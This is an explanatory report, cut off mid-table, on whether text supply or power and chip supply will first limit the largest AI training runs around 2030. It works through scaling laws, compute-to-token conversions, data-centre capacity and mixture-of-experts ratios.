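# Whether training data or hardware will limit the largest AI training runs of 2030

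## Tokens, parameters and training compute

Developers build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by processing large amounts of text on large amounts of hardware. Both amounts have grown quickly, and both have some upper limit. The question is whether the largest training runs around 2030 will be limited first by the supply of useful training data or by the supply of electric power and computer chips.

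Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, concluded in 2024 that training runs of about 2e29 arithmetic operations (a 2 followed by 29 zeros) would probably be possible by 2030, and that power was likely to be the first constraint. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) assume that compute is already outgrowing the supply of high-quality text. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch AI started with everything on the indexed web and adjusted for quality, while Lovelace and colleagues are referring to heavily filtered text and narrow fields such as mathematics and code.

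Hardware and training data are hard to compare because they come in different units. Engineers measure hardware in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers, and text in tokens. A 2030-scale run uses about 1e28 to 1e29 FLOP, with Epoch AI's 2e29 as the upper reference point. Telling whether the world has enough text for such a run requires converting FLOP into tokens, and the conversion depends on how large a model the developer chooses to train.

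### Parameters, loss and scaling laws

A token is a short piece of text, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes a large collection of web pages whose 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. Developers can also encode images, sound and video as tokens.

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model processes a huge body of general text in batches, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly with each batch to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant.

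The loss measures how bad the predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token, averaged over a body of text. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about one in seven. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts the loss of a larger run from the model's size and the amount of data. Developers need these formulas because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once.

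### Six operations per parameter per token

Kaplan and colleagues supplied the link between text and hardware:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens that the model processes.

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training performs per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction by multiplying an incoming number by each parameter and adding the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. The backward pass then works out how the parameters should change. It traces the error back to each layer's parameters and to the numbers that entered that layer, and each of these steps takes about as many operations as the forward pass, which adds four more per parameter. Training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that the AI laboratory DeepMind trained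 on 1.4 trillion tokens, therefore took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.9e23 FLOP.

The 6ND rule leaves out the compute a model uses to compare the tokens in a passage with one another, which grows with the length of the passage. Kaplan and colleagues dropped this term because it was small for their models, most of which read 1,024 tokens at a time. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports a fuller count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, with totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The rule is therefore accurate enough for forecasts that span a factor of ten.

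A sparse mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so for such a model N means these active parameters. The rule applies to pretraining. Post-training also takes compute but needs comparatively little collected text, so converting a developer's total compute into tokens will somewhat overstate the text involved.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Under C = 6ND, a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a big model on little text or a small model on a lot. The results of Kaplan and colleagues implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Several well-known models followed that pattern. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, each processed about 300 billion tokens, or between one and two tokens per parameter.

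Hoffmann and colleagues overturned the advice in 2022. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and described the final loss with this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the preceding text rarely determines the next word completely. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little data, and it shrinks as the number of tokens grows. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from the training runs.

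Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later reconstructed 240 of those runs from a published chart and re-estimated the constants as E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. These values give Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97, of which no amount of training could remove 1.82. The model's limited size adds 0.08 and the limited data adds 0.08. Ten times as much text would cut the data term by a factor of 2.3 and leave the size term unchanged.

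For a fixed product ND, the formula gives the lowest loss where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At that point, one per cent more parameters would reduce the loss as much as one per cent more tokens, so shifting compute from one to the other gains nothing. Researchers call this split between parameters and tokens compute-optimal. Because α and β are nearly equal, model size and data have to grow roughly in proportion to stay compute-optimal. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

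Hoffmann and colleagues tested their analysis by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its data, for about the same compute. Chinchilla did better on nearly every benchmark. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to the parameters shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models, so the losses they recorded for shorter training were higher than those models could have reached. This made training on less data look less effective than it was, which Hoffmann and colleagues believed contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

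The figure of 20 is less firm than its fame suggests. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split by three methods, and for a model of 10 trillion parameters, about the size at issue in a 2030-scale run, the results were far apart:

| Method | Tokens for 10 trillion parameters | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss along the training curves | 216 trillion | 22 |
| Models of different sizes on equal compute | 292 trillion | 29 |
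| Direct fit of the loss formula | 1,426 trillion | 143 |

A spread that wide could determine whether data or hardware is the limit, but most of it came from an error. Besiroglu and colleagues showed that the procedure for the direct fit had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. Their corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. At 1e28 FLOP, the same constants give roughly 155 trillion tokens for 11 trillion parameters, or 14 per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed a slight curvature in their own results that points the other way, towards smaller models and more text. It is hard to know which trend would hold at 1e28 FLOP, which is more than three million times larger than the 3e21 FLOP where the equal-compute experiments stopped.

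*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest training loss out of a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users often use a much higher ratio, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

### From compute to tokens

Let r stand for the number of tokens per parameter. Then N = D/r, and substituting this into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/r, or

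D = √(rC/6)

For a run of 1e28 FLOP at r = 20, rC/6 is 3.33e28. Its square root is 1.83e14, so the run needs about 183 trillion tokens, or some 130 trillion words at Kaplan and colleagues' ratio of tokens to words. Dividing the number of tokens by 20 gives a model of about 9 trillion parameters.

The number of tokens needed grows with the square root of compute. At the same ratio, a run of 1e26 FLOP needs 18 trillion tokens, so a hundred times the compute takes only ten times the text, with a model ten times as large. The number of tokens also grows with the square root of the ratio, so quadrupling the tokens per parameter only doubles the tokens needed for the same compute budget.

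Solving the formula for compute gives C = 6D²/r, the largest run that a stock of D tokens can support at r tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, 100 trillion tokens would support 3e27 FLOP and 200 trillion would support 1.2e28. Overestimating the world's text by a factor of two therefore overestimates the largest supportable run by a factor of four.

### Unique, processed and effective tokens

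All of this assumes that the model is trained on each token only once. Lovelace and colleagues point out that the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues makes the same assumption, and that real runs often violate it. When text is repeated, "the number of tokens" can mean several things.

Unique tokens are the tokens in a dataset, each counted once however often the run uses it. Processed tokens are all the tokens the model trains on, including repeats. Wikipedia made up 1 per cent of the 1.4 trillion tokens Chinchilla processed, or 14 billion, but the run went over Wikipedia 3.4 times, so only about 4 billion were unique. By contrast, the run used only 13 per cent of the computer code DeepMind had collected.

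The number of effective tokens in a set of repeated or lower-quality tokens is the number of fresh tokens that would have lowered the loss by the same amount. Chinchilla's 14 billion Wikipedia tokens, which included repeats, were presumably equivalent to between 4 billion and 14 billion fresh ones. Exactly how much a repeat helps has to be measured by experiment.

Hardware does the same work on a repeated token as on a new one, so D in C = 6ND counts all processed tokens, including repeats. The data term of the loss formula, however, falls only as effective tokens increase. When a developer repeats text many times, processed tokens grow faster than effective tokens, so the added compute lowers loss less than it would if used on new text.

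Data "binds" when a developer has the hardware for a run but cannot assemble the effective tokens that the compute-optimal split requires. The data limit is the amount of training compute at which this shortage begins. The hardware limit is the most training compute that one developer can get from the power and chips available to it. Data is the first constraint only if the data limit is lower than the hardware limit. A developer can still train beyond the data limit by putting the surplus compute into a larger model or more passes over the same text, but it gains less from that compute than it would with plentiful text.

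### The largest runs so far

Leading developers rarely disclose their training compute. Epoch AI estimates it from parameter count and dataset size where these are known, and otherwise from the hardware and the length of the run. As a last resort, it infers compute from benchmark scores. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models of known compute. Epoch AI's estimates include 2.1e25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, 3.8e25 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 4.6e26 for xAI's Grok 3.

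By September 2025, Epoch AI's highest estimate of training compute was about 5e26 FLOP, for Grok 4, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). In September 2026, an online Epoch AI summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

A newer figure is about twice as high. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives almost 1e27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI began to release in September 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, takes the same number from the New York Times, so both probably repeat one rough estimate. It is at least plausible, since an informal calculation on the forum LessWrong, in *My picture of the present in AI*, gives a similar figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That figure is 1.3e27 FLOP, based on 200,000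 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for three months at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

All these numbers cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it. Training compute also doesn't always increase from one flagship model to the next. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes a decrease between two successive OpenAI models.

A 2030-scale run would use 20 to 200 times the 5e26 FLOP of Grok 4, and the upper reference point of 2e29 FLOP is 400 times as large. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed constant, the number of tokens would have to grow by a factor of 4.5 to 14, or by 20 at the upper reference point. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Starting from 1e27 FLOP in September 2026, growth at that pace would lead to the first run of 1e28 FLOP in early 2028 and one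 of 2e29 FLOP around the end of 2029. Recent growth has been slower, with the largest published estimate only doubling between September 2025 and September 2026.

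## The training compute that power and chips would allow by 2030

Whether training compute can grow to 2e29 FLOP depends on how much power and how many chips one developer can use for a single run. Converting either supply into FLOP requires a few assumptions.

### From gigawatts to FLOP

For power, the conversion is

C = P × e × u × t

P is the power in watts, and e is the number of operations per second that the chips perform per watt at full speed. Utilisation, u, is the fraction of full speed that the chips reach in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds.

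Epoch AI's 2024 forecast starts from Nvidia's H100 chip, which draws 700 watts. The rest of the server and the network nearly double that, and cooling and power distribution add another fifth, so each chip needs about 1,700 watts in total. An H100 performs up to 1e15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 2e15 on less precise 8-bit numbers.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts. With 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation, the formula gives 4e25 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8e25.

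A run of 2e29 FLOP is about 5,000 times larger. With the same chips and methods it would need 135 gigawatts (GW), more than a quarter of what US power plants produced on average in 2023. Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce this:

- Chips would perform four times as many operations per watt by 2030, because efficiency had improved about 1.28-fold a year since 2010.
- Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which doubles the operations per watt again.
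- Runs would last three times as long, or about seven months, because their length had grown by 20 per cent a year.

Better chips, 8-bit numbers and a longer run together cut the power needed for 2e29 FLOP by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW. The first two save energy, but a longer run only spreads its energy use over more months. If runs stayed at 72 days, 2e29 FLOP would need about 17 GW.

Under the same assumptions, computing capacity equal to one H100 would need about 425 watts by 2030, so one gigawatt would power about 2.4 million H100-equivalents. At 8-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, these would perform about 5e27 FLOP a month.

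### How much one developer could use

A developer could train on a single campus or link several sites. For a single campus, Epoch AI expected 1 to 5 GW by 2030, enough for 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. The low end was similar to Amazon's existing 960 MW contract with a nuclear plant, and the high end came from reports of a campus that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering. Even a 5 GW campus would reach only about 7e28 FLOP in 100 days and would need over 300 days to reach 2e29.

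Linking data centres gives a training run access to more power. Each site processes part of a batch of training data, and the sites then exchange their proposed changes to the model's parameters. Epoch AI calculated that the connections between data centres could support a training run of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP by 2030, so power was a tighter constraint than the connections.

To estimate the power available to one training run, Epoch AI projected that US data centres would grow from about 40 GW of capacity in 2024 to 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might own a third of that AI capacity, roughly Google's share of AI chips at the start of 2024, and use 80 per cent of its share for training. One run could then use about 26 per cent of the AI capacity, or 8 GW. Allowing for a share of 16 to 40 per cent, runs of two to nine months and uncertain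 growth, Epoch AI estimated that a run could use 2 to 45 GW and reach 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP.

Chip supply would allow somewhat more compute than power would. The bottlenecks are high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors. If production grew by 30 to 100 per cent a year, one developer could train on 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, enough for 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. The middle estimate is 100 million H100-equivalents, which would allow 9e29 FLOP. All these ranges are 80 per cent confidence intervals, and many inputs are educated guesses.

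The 26 per cent share is far above current practice. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, a leading training run uses about 2.5 per cent of the world's installed AI computing capacity. The larger share is defensible because a hardware limit should reflect what a developer could do if it gave priority to one run, but actual runs may stay well below that limit. *AI in 2030* also extrapolates the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute to about 1e29 FLOP by 2030, and estimates that a cluster for such a run would cost about $200 billion.

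### Nesov's lower projection

Vladimir Nesov's online essay *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) projects only about 5e28 FLOP, from a $140 billion training system in 2028. Nesov extrapolated from the cost of recent systems, which rose from $4–5 billion for 100,000 H100s in 2024 to an expected $22–28 billion for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Two more years of growth at that pace would bring the cost to $140 billion, which Nesov considered borderline plausible.

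Nesov's estimate of 5e28 FLOP is a quarter of Epoch AI's 2e29 FLOP, but the hardware is almost the same. Nesov's system would perform 1.5e22 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI calculated that 16 million H100-equivalents could complete 2e29 FLOP in six months, and that many H100s perform 1.6e22 operations per second at the same precision. Nesov assumed 16-bit precision and a run of 3.5 months. Switching to 8-bit precision would raise the estimate to 1e29 FLOP, and also doubling the run to seven months would raise it to 2e29.

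They do differ on money. Costs would have to reach $770 billion by 2030 to stay on trend, and Nesov doubted that anyone would pay this unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. With a flat budget, compute would grow only as fast as computing gets cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year, and so would double between 2028 and 2030. A commenter on the essay objected that smaller profit margins at Nvidia could cut the cost of a data centre by 30 to 60 per cent. The same budget would then buy 1.4 to 2.5 times as much compute, but this would be a one-time gain.

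Epoch AI's 2024 forecast assessed what was technically feasible and left open whether developers would pay for it. It estimated that the hardware for a 2e29 FLOP training run would cost about $200 billion if the run lasted three months and about $100 billion if it lasted six, so its technical case does not depend on spending close to $770 billion.

### What companies have built by late 2026

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first among operating sites in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, is second with 946 megawatts. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order is uncertain, but campuses of about 1 gigawatt, the low end of the 2024 range,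 already exist. The largest campus under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

Computing capacity has grown faster than power because newer chips are more efficient. The record computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* cites Epoch AI estimates of 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 today and 5.1 million at OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico, the largest expected for 2030.

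These plans also provide a check on the assumed fourfold gain in efficiency. The New Mexico site should have 1,750 megawatts for computing hardware. Adding a fifth for cooling gives about 410 watts per H100-equivalent, slightly better than the 425 watts in the 2024 forecast. The figure for Fairwater is worse, at about 600 watts. The assumption therefore looks reasonable for the newest sites but optimistic for a mix of older and newer ones.

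The New Mexico site could perform about 2e28 FLOP in two months and about 1e29 in nine. Reaching 3e29, the top of Epoch AI's range for a single campus, would take a much larger site than any now under construction, and there is little time left to build one. In an article on lead times, Epoch AI estimated that very large data centres take one to three years to build and argued that such delays would slow the growth of compute. One of its examples was Meta's Hyperion site, which it expected in late 2029 or 2030 but now expects to be complete in 2028.

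For linked sites, the 2024 power forecast now looks cautious. La Nación's *Estos son los países que más albergan centros de datos* reports a Stanford University estimate that AI data centres worldwide had 29.6 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central projection for the United States alone was 30 GW in 2030. The International Energy Agency expects another 120 GW of data centres worldwide by the end of the decade, three quarters of it for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Adding that 90 GW to the 2025 estimate implies around 120 GW for AI. A developer with 26 per cent of that would have about 31 GW, enough for 3e29 FLOP in two months.

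By 2027, OpenAI may have more power capacity than the 8 GW that Epoch AI gave in 2024 as its central estimate for the largest training run of 2030. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW in 2025 and internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. OpenAI also has to serve its users and run experiments, so it could not easily put most of its capacity into one run in 2027, but it would have three more years to add capacity by 2030.

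Chip supply is also growing quickly. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 20 million AI chips in the world's data centres, growing at a pace that would bring the total to about 200 million by the end of 2028. If these count as H100-equivalents, a tenth of the 2028 stock would be 20 million, the low end of the 2024 chip range, and 26 per cent would be about 52 million. Two more years of growth could plausibly take one developer to the middle estimate of 100 million.

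Money is less of an obstacle than it seemed when Nesov wrote. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital investment in 2025, and Quartz (2026) reports a projection of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. Nesov's $140 billion system would cost less than a quarter of the 2026 projection, though the companies also have to pay for capacity to serve their customers. Kiplinger reports that the New Mexico site will cost about $60 billion. At the same price per H100-equivalent, the 16 million needed for a six-month run of 2e29 FLOP would cost nearly $190 billion.

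Power grids and local opposition could still slow construction. Tom's Hardware reports that the International Energy Agency considers the grid a significant bottleneck because transmission lines can take several times longer to build than data centres. In Utah, opposition and lawsuits have delayed the start of Stratos, a project that could eventually use 9 GW.

### Shorter runs

Run length is the assumption in the 2024 forecast that has held up worst. Epoch AI later found that leading language models' training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs of more than about nine months make no economic sense, because chips and algorithms keep improving and a developer who starts later can eventually overtake one who started earlier on worse hardware. If that growth continued, runs would reach nine months around May 2027. But in *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI noted recent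 reports that leading runs had levelled off at around two months.

A two-month run on the 6 GW in the 2024 calculation would yield only about 6e28 FLOP, and reaching 2e29 FLOP in that time would take 20 GW. The two-month length reflects developers' current preferences more than a physical limit, because they could lengthen their runs again if hardware became scarce, although they would then release models later.

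Epoch AI's 2024 ranges still hold because higher-than-expected power offsets shorter training runs. The low end of the range for linked sites, 2e28 FLOP, now looks pessimistic, since a single site could reach it in two months. The high end still requires a very long run and an unusually large share of the world's AI capacity.

### Low, middle and high hardware limits

Three values cover most of the plausible range for 2030. The power figures include cooling and assume 425 watts per H100-equivalent, 8-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation.

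| Hardware limit | Training compute | Power | H100-equivalents | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2e28 FLOP | 2 GW | 5 million | 2 months |
| Middle | 2e29 FLOP | 10 GW | 24 million | 4 months |
| High | 2e30 FLOP | 45 GW | 106 million | 9 months |

The low limit is based on a two-month run using only the largest site now expected for 2030. The middle limit matches Epoch AI's 2024 conclusion but is based on more power and a shorter run. Its 10 GW is about what OpenAI expects to have in total in 2027, so a leading developer could plausibly set that much aside for one run three years later. The high limit combines the top of Epoch AI's power range for linked sites with its longest run. That run would use over a third of the roughly 120 GW that AI data centres worldwide may have by 2030.

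## How many tokens a 2030-scale run would use

The amount of text a run within these hardware limits would use depends on r, the number of tokens per parameter. The best ratio varies between datasets, but developers will probably choose one higher than Chinchilla's 20, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run and leading models now use only a small part of their parameters on each token.

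### Why the best ratio varies between datasets

*Slowdown After 2028* compares two results for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Hoffmann and colleagues found that about 20 tokens per parameter was best at 6e23 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3 report put the optimum at about 40 for a run of 4e25 FLOP on Meta's own data. Meta used 3.8e25 FLOP to train its largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter.

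Text quality could explain the difference. Nesov suggests that average quality falls as datasets grow, which would raise the ratio under the loss formula. Suppose each token in a larger, worse dataset lowers the loss only as much as half a token of the original text. The data term then becomes B/(D/2)^β. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the best model for the same compute is 30 per cent smaller and processes 43 per cent more tokens, so the ratio doubles.

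If lower-quality text is why Meta's optimum was higher, a forecast could easily count text quality twice. A ratio of 40 tokens per parameter would already allow for worse text, so it should be compared with the raw amount of text available. A forecast that first discounts the supply for quality should use a ratio closer to 20.

### Over-training

The compute-optimal ratio takes no account of what the finished model costs to run. Answering a user takes only the forward pass, or two operations per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. If users put T tokens through the model over its lifetime, the total compute is

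C_life = 6ND + 2NT

A smaller model uses less compute per token in both training and use, and extra training tokens add only to the training compute. A developer who expects heavy use can therefore save compute overall by training a smaller model on more text until it matches a larger model's loss.

For example, take the compute-optimal model for 1e28 FLOP under the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues. A model half its size needs 2.5 times as many tokens to match its loss. Here is what each would cost if users put 1,000 trillion tokens through it:

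| | Compute-optimal model | Half-size model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10.8 trillion | 5.4 trillion |
| Training tokens | 155 trillion | 389 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 14 | 72 |
| Training compute | 1.00e28 FLOP | 1.26e28 FLOP |
| Compute for users | 2.16e28 FLOP | 1.08e28 FLOP |
| Total | 3.16e28 FLOP | 2.34e28 FLOP |

The half-size model takes 26 per cent more compute to train but 26 per cent less in total. Its total compute falls below the original model's once users have put about 240 trillion tokens through it. Shrinking the model further soon stops saving compute. A quarter-size model would need 18 times the original number of training tokens, and its training alone would take 4.5e28 FLOP.

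More generally, the cheapest model for a given loss satisfies

αA/N^α = (1 + T/3D) × βB/D^β

With no users, T is zero and this is the condition for compute-optimal training. As T grows relative to D, the best model is smaller and trained for longer. For 1,000 trillion tokens of use, the model that takes the least total compute has about 49 per cent of the compute-optimal number of parameters, so the half-size model in the table is very close to the optimum.

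Over-training is common enough that *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) cautions against comparing its compute-optimal models directly with many published ones. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) accounts for how much a model is expected to be used when it compares designs.

But over-training is optional, because a developer who runs short of text can train a larger model on less text and accept higher running costs. Over-training therefore increases the number of tokens developers want without lowering the data limit, which depends on the compute-optimal ratio.

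### Sparse mixture-of-experts models

Sparse models raise the compute-optimal ratio itself. Each layer of a dense language model contains a feed-forward network, a block of parameters that processes each token separately. A sparse mixture-of-experts model replaces this block with many such networks, called experts. A small trained component called the router scores each expert for the current token. The few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) describes this routing, calls the design a de facto standard, and lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 among the models that use it.

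At 1:32 sparsity, one expert in 32 is active for each token. The others do not process that token, so they add almost nothing to the training compute. The active parameters are those of the active experts plus those of the parts of the model that process every token, such as the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another.

Experts that are inactive for one token still add capacity, because other tokens use them. A developer can therefore reduce the compute used per token and lose less capacity than by shrinking a dense model, then use the saved compute to train on more tokens. This raises the optimal number of tokens per active parameter.

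Abnar and colleagues, who worked at Apple and MIT, measured this effect. They trained models at five compute budgets from 3e19 to 1e21 FLOP, with between 0 and 98 per cent of the experts inactive. For each combination of budget and sparsity they varied the size of the model, fitted a curve to the losses and found the size with the lowest loss. They report the best number of active parameters, Nₐ, and the ratio follows as r = C/(6Nₐ²):

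| Training compute | Dense | 75% of experts inactive | 90% | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3e19 FLOP | 46 | 54 | 88 | 139 | 217 |
| 6e19 FLOP | 39 | 60 | 101 | 145 | 242 |
| 1e20 FLOP | 39 | 56 | 81 | 145 | 239 |
| 3e20 FLOP | 30 | 50 | 76 | 135 | 243 |
| 1e21 FLOP | 20 | 51 | 74 | 99 | – |

Nesov read the same results as a threefold increase in tokens per active parameter over dense models at 1:8 sparsity, and a sixfold increase at 1:32. Multiplying Llama 3's ratio of 40 by these factors gave 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter.

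Both factors are near the top of what the measurements support. The table has no column for 1:8 or 1:32, but interpolating gives an increase of 1.7 to 3.4 times at 1:8 and 3.8 to 6.2 times at 1:32. The ratios themselves are roughly 70 to 90 at 1:8 and 175 to 190 at 1:32. A ratio of 240 is therefore a reasonable high estimate for a very sparse model. Using 185 instead would reduce the number of tokens by only 12 per cent.

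The measurements are also open to doubt. Li, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, object that Abnar and colleagues trained models of up to 30 billion parameters with only 1e20 FLOP, which probably left the largest ones undertrained. According to the revised version of *Parameters vs FLOPs*, the formula that Abnar and colleagues fitted to their results explained 99 per cent of the variation in the losses used for fitting, but only 68 per cent among held-out models with 98 per cent of experts inactive.

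The training settings may also have affected the results. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) reports that the best learning rate and batch size change with sparsity. Abnar and colleagues tried several learning rates but used the same batch size throughout. This is a serious concern because Kaplan and colleagues had already misjudged how much data a model needs after choosing poor settings.

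### Later evidence on sparsity

Other experiments also show that sparse models need more text. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) compares sparse and dense models on identical datasets and finds that, at any compute budget, the best sparse model uses less compute per token and trains on more tokens than the best dense model. The experiments differ on how sparse a model should be.

Li and colleagues compared models with the same total number of parameters. At 9.1e20 FLOP, a dense model with 2 billion parameters processed 65 billion tokens, while the sparsest model, with 8.7 per cent of its parameters active, processed 541 billion. But models with about 20 per cent of their parameters active performed best, at both 2 billion and 7 billion total parameters. Fixing the total makes sense when memory is scarce, since hardware has to store the inactive experts too, but a developer with plenty of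 memory would use a sparser model.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) lets the total vary. At a fixed number of operations, its fitted loss kept falling as models became sparser, up to the sparsest in its data, which had over 98 per cent of their parameters inactive. On real hardware, however, very sparse models waste time moving data between chips. In one comparison on 512 chips, the sparsest model took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the least sparse one.

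Taking these delays into account, Sarkar and colleagues calculated the best model for 256 Nvidia B200 chips running for 20 days. It has 96 experts in each layer and uses two for each token, so 14.5 billion of its about 330 billion parameters are active. It would train on 1.42 trillion tokens, or 98 per active parameter. That is less than half the ratio that Abnar and colleagues' results imply for a similar share of inactive experts.

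The chips would also run at 12 per cent of their full speed. The hardware limits for 2030 assume 40 per cent, and at 12 per cent the middle limit of 2e29 FLOP would fall to about 6e28. A leading developer could probably exceed 12 per cent with faster connections and more engineering, but extreme sparsity may both reduce the available compute and increase the text needed per unit of compute.

A low training loss may also be the wrong target. Nakamura and colleagues trained sparse models on 125 billion tokens and tested them on factual questions and school mathematics. Adding experts kept lowering the training loss and improving the factual answers, but past some point it made the mathematics worse. Reasoning peaked at around 20 tokens per parameter, counting inactive experts. Neither reinforcement learning after pretraining nor extra compute when answering removed the effect.

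Models chosen for the lowest loss use far fewer than 20 tokens per total parameter. In Abnar and colleagues' experiments, the best model at 98 per cent sparsity and 1e20 FLOP had 6.6, and Sarkar and colleagues' example has 4.3. If one parameter in 20 is active, 20 tokens per total parameter means 400 per active parameter, and a run of 1e28 FLOP would use 816 trillion tokens. A developer could also reach 20 tokens per total parameter with fewer experts, which would take less text. Nakamura and colleagues found that denser models sometimes did better on mathematics once the number of active parameters was large.

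### Token superposition

Some training methods save compute by going through text faster. Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* describes one from 2026. For roughly the first 20 to 40 per cent of training steps, the model reads groups of neighbouring tokens instead of single ones. It averages the numbers that represent the tokens in a group, processes the average as one token, and predicts which tokens the next group will contain, but not their order. It then trains on single tokens as usual, so the finished model works like any other.

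The largest test used a sparse model with 10 billion parameters, of which 1 billion were active. Ordinary training took 1.05 trillion tokens and 12,311 chip-hours. Training with groups of 16 tokens used nearly twice as much text (2 trillion tokens) but 61 per cent less chip time (4,768 chip-hours), and it reached a slightly lower loss.

C = 6ND no longer gives the amount of text in such a run, because the model processes a whole group of tokens with about as much compute as a single token. If a share f of the steps uses groups of s tokens, the run processes 1 + f(s − 1) times as much text as usual. This factor was about 4.8 in the largest test. With the same settings, a run of 1e28 FLOP at a nominal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would process roughly 870 trillion tokens instead of 183 trillion.

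Nous Research acknowledges that the method uses more data to save compute and is counterproductive when text is scarcer than compute. With the same number of tokens, ordinary training gave a lower loss. A developer short of text would not use the method, so it has little bearing on the data limit, but it gives developers with plenty of text another reason to use more of it.

### Tokens needed at 1e28 to 2e29 FLOP

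The table gives the number of processed tokens, in trillions, for ordinary training at four ratios:

| Tokens per active parameter | Basis | 1e28 FLOP | 1e29 FLOP | 2e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Chinchilla | 183 | 577 | 816 |
| 40 | Llama 3 | 258 | 816 | 1,155 |
| 120 | Nesov's estimate at 1:8 sparsity | 447 | 1,414 | 2,000 |
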